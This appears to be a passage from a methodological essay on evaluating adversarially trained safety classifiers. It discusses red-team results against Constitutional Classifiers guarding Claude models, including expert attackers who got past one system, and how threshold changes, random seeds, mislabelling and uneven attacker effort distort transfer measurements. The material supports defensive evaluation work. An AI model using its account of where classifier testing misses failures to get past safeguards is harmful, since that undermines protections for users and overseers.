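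The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives a more direct comparison. People attacked four successive systems, trying to find a single method that would get a model to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious success is a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column is the share of requests in ordinary use that each system refused.

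| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Successes per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The newer systems refused fewer ordinary requests than the last generation did, so their robustness did not come from blocking more. But the numbers of successes are small. If the production system were no better than the last generation and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. For the three newer systems together, which had 8 successes in 993,000 attempts, the corresponding chance is between 4% and 5%, which is moderate evidence of a real improvement.

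The systems also guarded three different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to attackers between tests. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that changing the model between the first two systems made much difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

The second system also differed from the first in what the classifier reads, not in a round of adversarial retraining. The last-generation system judged the model's answer without seeing the request that led to it, while the exchange classifier reads both together. Anthropic used its existing request classifier in this new role without training it specially. Even if the whole difference between the two success rates is real, it is evidence for giving a classifier more context, not for training it on more attacks.

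The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the paid programme found a method that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert attackers outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

Before building the exchange classifier, Anthropic searched for new attacks on its last-generation design and found two kinds of weakness that earlier testing had missed. This shows why it is useful to keep attacking old versions. If the team had first found these weaknesses in a later system, it might have blamed them on the changes it had just made. The finding is not an example of backward transfer, because nobody had made those attacks for a newer system.

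The team also compared several classifiers on a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. It excluded anyone whose earlier attacks were in the training data, so that a classifier couldn't score well by recognising a particular attacker's habits. The selection of exchanges could still affect the result. If the attackers were facing a classifier that reads text, the set may contain unusually many exchanges that such classifiers miss. That would favour a detector that works differently, such as the one the team built to read the guarded model's internal activity. This detector did almost as well as a text classifier that needs much more computation. The text classifiers' errors resembled one another more than they resembled the detector's.

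Only eight attacks succeeded on the three newer systems. Anthropic could run them against the previous generation, but even if all eight worked there, the share of new failures could be as high as 31%, by the same calculation as for the earlier zero results. The team would learn more by also including partial successes, such as attacks that got an answer to only one or two questions.

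## When one-way transfer misleads, and the controls that expose it

Forward transfer can be low and backward transfer high even when a classifier has learned nothing from retraining. Lowering the threshold or switching to a different network alone can produce this pattern. Chance, wrong labels and the attackers' habits also distort the two transfer rates, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Developers can check for all of these, and the easiest checks need only the models, attacks and logs they already have.

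### A filter that blocks more

Suppose version 1 of the threat filter blocks messages that score above 0.50, and attackers find 1,000 threats that score below that. Of these, 600 score between 0.30 and 0.50. The developers lower the threshold to 0.30, change nothing else, and call the result version 2. It blocks those 600 threats but misses the other 400, so forward transfer is 40%. Any threat that evades version 2 by scoring below 0.30 also evades version 1, so backward transfer is 100%.

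If most of the texts added for retraining are threats, the network may learn to score every message slightly higher, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold but is less visible.

Developers can detect this by comparing how many harmless messages each version blocks. Suppose version 1 blocks 1% and version 2 blocks 3%. To make version 1 also block 3%, developers must lower its threshold to 0.30, and 600 of the stored attacks then no longer fool it. The remaining 400 fool both versions, so forward transfer is 100% and the apparent repair disappears.

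Tightening the more lenient version is better than loosening the stricter one. Loosening a version adds failures that the stored attacks don't include, because attackers could not submit texts that the version blocked at the time.

The injury filter passes this check, because its last version blocked slightly fewer harmless sentences than the baseline did.

Two versions that block the same share of harmless messages overall can still differ on one subject. A new version might block 2% of all harmless messages, as before, but far more of those about cars than the old version did. If the attackers wrote mostly about brakes, the new version would also block more of their attacks, which would look like a repair. Developers should also compare the versions on harmless messages that resemble the attacks.

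### Attacks that fail by chance

Some attacks on version 1 fail against version 2 only because of chance differences in training. Developers can measure this effect by running the stored attacks on a copy of version 1 retrained with a different random seed and recording the share that still succeed, f₀. If f₀ is 60%, a forward transfer of 30% means adversarial training halved the success rate of the old attacks. Comparing 30% with the attacks' 100% success rate on the original version 1 would suggest that it had repaired 70% of the failures.

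Chance also lowers backward transfer, so version 2 needs a reseeded copy too. Let b₀ be the share of attacks on version 2 that fool its copy. The rough corrections are

$$f_{\text{adj}} = \frac{f}{f_0}, \qquad b_{\text{adj}} = \frac{b}{b_0}$$

If b is 72% and b₀ is 80%, the adjusted value is 90%, and the share of failures that seem new falls from 28% to 10%. Dividing b by b₀ assumes that chance and retraining defeat attacks independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

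An f₀ of about 60% is realistic for many-step gradient attacks. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), many-step attacks on one photograph classifier fooled a separately trained copy 54% to 65% of the time, compared with 37% to 45% for a single-step attack. Attacks written by people seem to depend less on the seed, since the retrained models of Bartolo and colleagues still failed on 80% to 89% of the questions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), larger pixel changes transferred more often between two copies of one network, so testers should measure f₀ with the same attack they use for f.

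The right control also depends on how the developers made the later version. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They saved each network after each of the three epochs (passes through the training data) before the last. They also trained three more networks by the same method with different seeds. They then made attacks against all six and tested those attacks on the final network.

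Attacks on the three earlier epochs transferred better than attacks on the three reseeded networks. To measure transfer, Zheng and colleagues compared the number of attacks that fooled each network, and also the loss that the attacks caused. For every earlier epoch, both ratios were above 0.93. The reseeded networks had the same design, data and training method as the final one, so their lower transfer must come from the seed. (The first ratio compares totals, so it doesn't show whether the same images fooled both networks.)

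If developers make version 2 by training version 1 a little further, most old attacks should therefore still work unless the new data has repaired something. The control is version 1 trained further on its old data for the same number of steps. If they train version 2 from scratch, the control is version 1 retrained from scratch with a new seed. If they select the best of several trained models, they should select the control the same way. Ziegler and colleagues kept the best of 25 models for each version, so an exact control would also be the best of 25.

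The number of copies developers need to train with different random seeds depends on what they are measuring. *TREND* (2020) trained ten copies each of several image networks and found that the number of attacks that transferred varied little between seeds. *DACE* (2026) reports similar stability for language models trained together with an automated attacker. On one set of attacks, the success rates for two training methods differed by 12.8 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6 points across three seeds. The same methods differed in compliance with harmless requests by no more than the variation between seeds.

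Other measures are much less stable. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change alters the answer. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), its standard deviation across seeds is larger than the improvements recent papers report. Three copies of each version are a sensible start, with more if the results differ widely.

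Different attacks can succeed each time even when the success rate is stable. Yan and colleagues' two image networks had equal accuracy but disagreed on one image in ten. Developers therefore need the reseeded control to interpret transfer even when every copy has the same overall error rate. With enough copies, they can also score each attack by the share of copies it fools. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used a similar approach. It trained 102 classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, used two to make attacks, and tested them on the other 100.

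Researchers can also attack several copies at once. In the 2020 photograph experiment, one many-step attack fooled a new copy 54% to 57% of the time when the researchers built the attack from a single network, 91% to 92% when they used five, and about 98% when they used fifteen. Such attacks are better for testing what a classifier learned from its training data, because few of them depend on one network's quirks. But users rely on a single network that has its own quirks, so developers still need to attack the version they intend to deploy.

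### Harmless texts recorded as attacks

If a labeller marks a harmless message as a threat, every good filter will pass it, and the matrix will count it as a failure of every version. This raises both transfer rates. Suppose a share q of the attacks on version 2 are really harmless, version 1 passes a share h of those, and backward transfer for the genuine attacks is b. The measured rate is then

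$$b_{\text{measured}} = qh + (1-q)\,b$$

With q at 30%, h at 90% and b at 50%, the measured rate is 27% + 35% = 62%. Only 38% of failures therefore appear new in the matrix, although half of the genuine failures are new.

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because labelling errors make up a larger share of its recorded failures. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 texts, of which 50 are harmless but labelled as threats. Version 1 passes 200 of the genuine threats and 45 of the harmless texts, so 18% of its recorded failures are labelling errors. Version 2 passes only 50 genuine threats and the same 45 harmless texts, so the share rises to 47%.

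Attacks are also harder to label than ordinary text. In the injury study, labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary sentences and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Published sets of harmful requests have the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a widely cited study of attacks on chat models. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

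Automatic judges are a further source of error. Testers of language-model systems often have a second model decide whether an attack worked. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

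In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's true and false positive rates are 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. An update that changes only how a system words its refusals could produce a similar difference. The paper cites a report that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

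Developers can correct this by having new people label the attacks without knowing which version each attack was for or which versions it fooled. These labellers should be able to mark a text as unclear, and the developers should report the transfer rates for clear cases separately. In the example above, removing the 30% of attacks that are harmless brings backward transfer back to 50%. The attacks that transferred should be relabelled as well as those that did not, because a tester who rechecks only the apparent new failures will discard some as labelling errors and leave similar errors among the apparent old failures.

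If developers use an automatic judge, they should check a sample of its decisions for each version, since equal overall accuracy is not enough.

### Attackers who search in the same places

People who attack every version with the same methods find only the failures those methods reach. Suppose the usual methods reach 300 of version 2's failures, of which 285 are old. Another 200 failures require different methods, and 120 of those are new. The attackers would measure backward transfer at 95%, although the true figure over all 500 failures is 73%. Hiring more people who use the same methods would increase confidence in the 95% figure without correcting it.

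If the developers used the same tricks to collect training data, forward transfer will be too low. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reports an early example. Its attack adds a misleading sentence to a passage, and a model then answers a question about the passage. A model retrained on such passages resisted most of the attacks, but it did almost as badly as the original model on a modified version. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the kind of wrong answer the attack usually suggested.

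Finding no new failures is evidence only if the search would probably have found them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how much evidence. Adapted to this question, let q₁ be the chance that a search reports a new failure if retraining has created some, and q₀ the chance that it reports one by mistake if there are none. After n independent searches that report nothing, the odds that new failures exist change by a factor of

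$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one clean search divides the odds by nine, but if q₀ is 85%, even five clean searches divide them by less than eight. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the odds don't change however many searches are run. For the same reason, the size of a test is a poor guide to its value. In one of Kaur's examples, getting no harmful output from 520 fixed prompts lowers the odds of a 0.1% failure rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by only 23%.

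Developers can estimate q₁ by planting new failures. They could train several copies of version 2 to let through a kind of threat that version 1 blocks, such as threats worded as garage reminders, and give these to attackers along with normal copies. The planted failures should be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. If attackers find the planted failure in six out of ten altered copies, and report a false one in one out of ten normal copies, then a search that finds no new failures in the real version 2 multiplies the odds that it has any by 0.4/0.9. This would lower a starting estimate of 50% to 31%. If attackers never find the planted failures, then finding none in the real version 2 is little evidence that it has none.

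A direct way to look for new failures is to test version 2 on threats that version 1 handled correctly. Attackers usually write many drafts before one succeeds. If the developers have kept the drafts that version 1 blocked, they can run them through version 2 in minutes. Suppose version 2 passes 60 of 20,000 blocked drafts, and labellers confirm that 45 of the 60 are real threats. Those 45 are new failures, found without attacking version 2. Many may be near-copies of one another, so developers should group them before counting.

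Attackers can search for threats that version 1 blocks but version 2 lets through, checking both versions' scores as they edit each threat. This finds new failures that an ordinary search might take months to reach, but it is little help in estimating how common they are.

Automating such a search may be difficult. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to write texts on which two classifiers gave very different answers. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly flagged a harmless text, and the model's texts were too similar to one another. The researchers also had no automatic way to tell whether a text really described an injury.

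The remaining control is to test with new attackers and new methods. The researcher who got a plain description of a death past the injury filter used different tactics from the contractors. For image classifiers, testers should use several attack programs, because attacks made for a robust model sometimes fool other models too, and gradient masking can make an attack program's search fail.

### More effort on one version than another

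Transfer can look more one-way than it is when attackers have had more time with the old version than the new one, often months compared with days. Suppose they find 40 attacks on each version in the first 20 hours, mostly with familiar tricks, and 38 of each 40 fool the other version. Both transfer rates are 95%. They then spend another 180 hours on version 1 and find 160 more attacks, many of which barely get past it. Only 100 of these also fool version 2. Forward transfer falls to 138 out of 200, or 69%, while backward transfer stays at 95%, so the extra hours alone make it look as if version 2 repaired version 1's weaknesses.

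If the log includes times, the developers can correct this afterwards by comparing only the attacks from the first 20 hours on each version, but it is better to plan equal budgets from the start. In the injury study, a clock stopped after five minutes without activity, so idle time did not count as searching. The software also rescaled each version's scores so that the threshold always appeared as 5%. Otherwise contractors could have used the threshold to tell the versions apart and changed how hard they worked.

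The number of tries matters as much as the hours if the classifier's answers vary from one run to the next, as they can when a language model does the classifying. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack on a chat model succeeded for 89% of requests and another for 31%. The comparison used the best of 392 sampled answers per request for the first attack, but a single answer for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

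Replaying stored attacks can create the same imbalance. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of tries. Someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once and recording the attack as successful. If the developers later replay it once against version 2, it will probably fail, but it would probably fail against version 1 too. They should replay every attack the same number of times on every version, including the version it was made for. The diagonal of the matrix, normally 100% by construction, then shows how often the attacks work against an unchanged classifier.

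### Better networks and more data

Developers often change several things in a new version, and some of these changes produce one-way transfer without any adversarial training. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured transfer between two image classifiers with different designs, VGG13 and DenseNet121. Attacks on VGG13 fooled DenseNet121 in 19.1% of cases, while attacks on DenseNet121 fooled VGG13 in 58.7%. If a developer had replaced VGG13 with DenseNet121 during a round of adversarial training, the results would have looked like a successful repair.

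Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, can be enough to produce one-way transfer. *TREND* found that attacks on networks trained with SGD transferred well to networks trained with Adam, but attacks on Adam networks did not transfer well to SGD networks. A developer who switched from Adam to SGD between versions would therefore see low forward transfer (old to new) and high backward transfer (new to old).

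To isolate the effect of adversarial training, developers should keep the network and the training procedure the same. They also need to know how much ordinary data would have helped. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions about the same passages without a model. They then trained models on equal amounts of each kind. The table shows how often two models gave exactly the right answer to held-out questions that had fooled BERT.

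| Training questions (about 11,300 in each case) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| From the original dataset | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| New, written without a model | 33.6% | 42.9% |
| New, written to fool BERT | 34.4% | 49.2% |

Compared with training on the original data, training on adversarial questions raised BERT's score by 26 percentage points, but training on ordinary new questions raised it by 25. The difference is well within the variation between training runs. For RoBERTa, the ordinary questions account for 86% of the gain, and the remaining 6 points do seem to come from the adversarial questions. On twelve other question-answering datasets, however, models trained on adversarial questions generally did worse than models trained on ordinary ones.

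An older dataset is a weaker control. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 questions written to fool it, and it answered 37.4% of further questions of that kind exactly right. It scored 15.6% on the same test after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The 22-point difference may overstate the benefit of adversarial data, because other workers had written the SQuAD questions for an earlier project. Judging by the results of Kaushik and colleagues, some of the difference may come from training BERT on questions by the same workers, written under the same instructions as the test questions.

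For a threat filter, the best control is a version trained on the same number of new threats, written by the same people without seeing the filter's scores. Suppose forward transfer is 35% to this control and 30% to the adversarially trained version. Most of the repair would then come from new data of any kind, and writing the threats as attacks on the filter would have added five percentage points. The injury study held the amount of data constant, but it had no version trained on newly written ordinary texts.

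### When low backward transfer is a good sign

Low backward transfer can also mislead. Suppose f is 4% and b is 40%, so 60% of the failures that attackers find in version 2 are new. The developers might conclude that retraining had done more harm than good and go back to version 1. But if attackers sample failures evenly, the new failures as a share of all the old ones are

$$\frac{f\,(1-b)}{b} = \frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.4} = 6\%$$

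For every 1,000 old failures, retraining repaired 960 and added 60 new ones, leaving 100 failures in total. As in the earlier case where 50 new failures replaced 950 old ones, b is low mainly because few old failures remain.

With even sampling, the total number of failures has fallen whenever f is lower than b, however low b is. Chance usually lowers both rates by similar amounts, so this comparison is less sensitive to the random seed than either rate alone. It is still sensitive to uneven effort and to attackers who find some failures more easily than others, so the developers should also check that attacks take longer to find.

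The total does not show how serious the failures are. If the 60 new failures include plain death threats and the 960 repaired ones were obscure hints, version 1 might be safer. Labellers can rate each attack's severity while they check its label.

Instead of choosing between the two versions, the developers could run both and block any message that either one flags. This combined system would miss only the 40 threats that both versions miss, but it would block more harmless messages. If each version blocks 2% of harmless messages, and half of those are blocked by both, the combined system blocks 3%. The developers should compare it with version 2 alone, set to block 3% of harmless messages.

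### A protocol in order of cost

Some precautions have to be in place before the first attack. Each version needs a fixed threshold and an equal search budget, and attackers should not know which version they are attacking. The developers should also keep every draft, with its score and the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many faulty comparisons cannot be corrected later unless the original researchers kept very detailed records.

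The table lists the other controls, starting with the one that takes the least time. The figures for computing and search time come from the injury study, where each training run took 12 hours on one graphics processor.

| Control | Approximate cost | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Match false-positive rates and run the stored attacks again | Minutes of computing | Version 2 only blocks more |
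| Replay each attack several times on the version it was made for | Minutes of computing | Attacks that succeeded by luck |
| Run version 1's blocked drafts on version 2 | Minutes of computing and some labelling | New failures that attackers missed |
| Relabel all the attacks without showing which versions they fooled | A few days of labelling | Harmless texts counted as failures |
| Train at least three reseeded copies of each version | 12 hours of computing per copy | Repairs and new failures due to chance |
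| Train a version on new ordinary data | The same computing, plus the cost of writing the data | Gains that did not need attacks |
| Bring in new attackers with new methods | Roughly 100 hours of work per version | Failures outside the usual search |

The cost of new ordinary data varies most. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies, to collect more than 150,000 questions across their three groups. A filter's developers would need far fewer texts, and could save time by having some of their writers work without the filter from the start.

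Developers can stop early if a cheap control removes the effect. For example, if forward transfer rises to 95% once the false-positive rates match, almost no repair is left to explain, and training more copies would be a waste. If the pattern remains after the cheaper checks, the money is best spent on new attackers, because none of the other controls can reveal a kind of failure that nobody has looked for.
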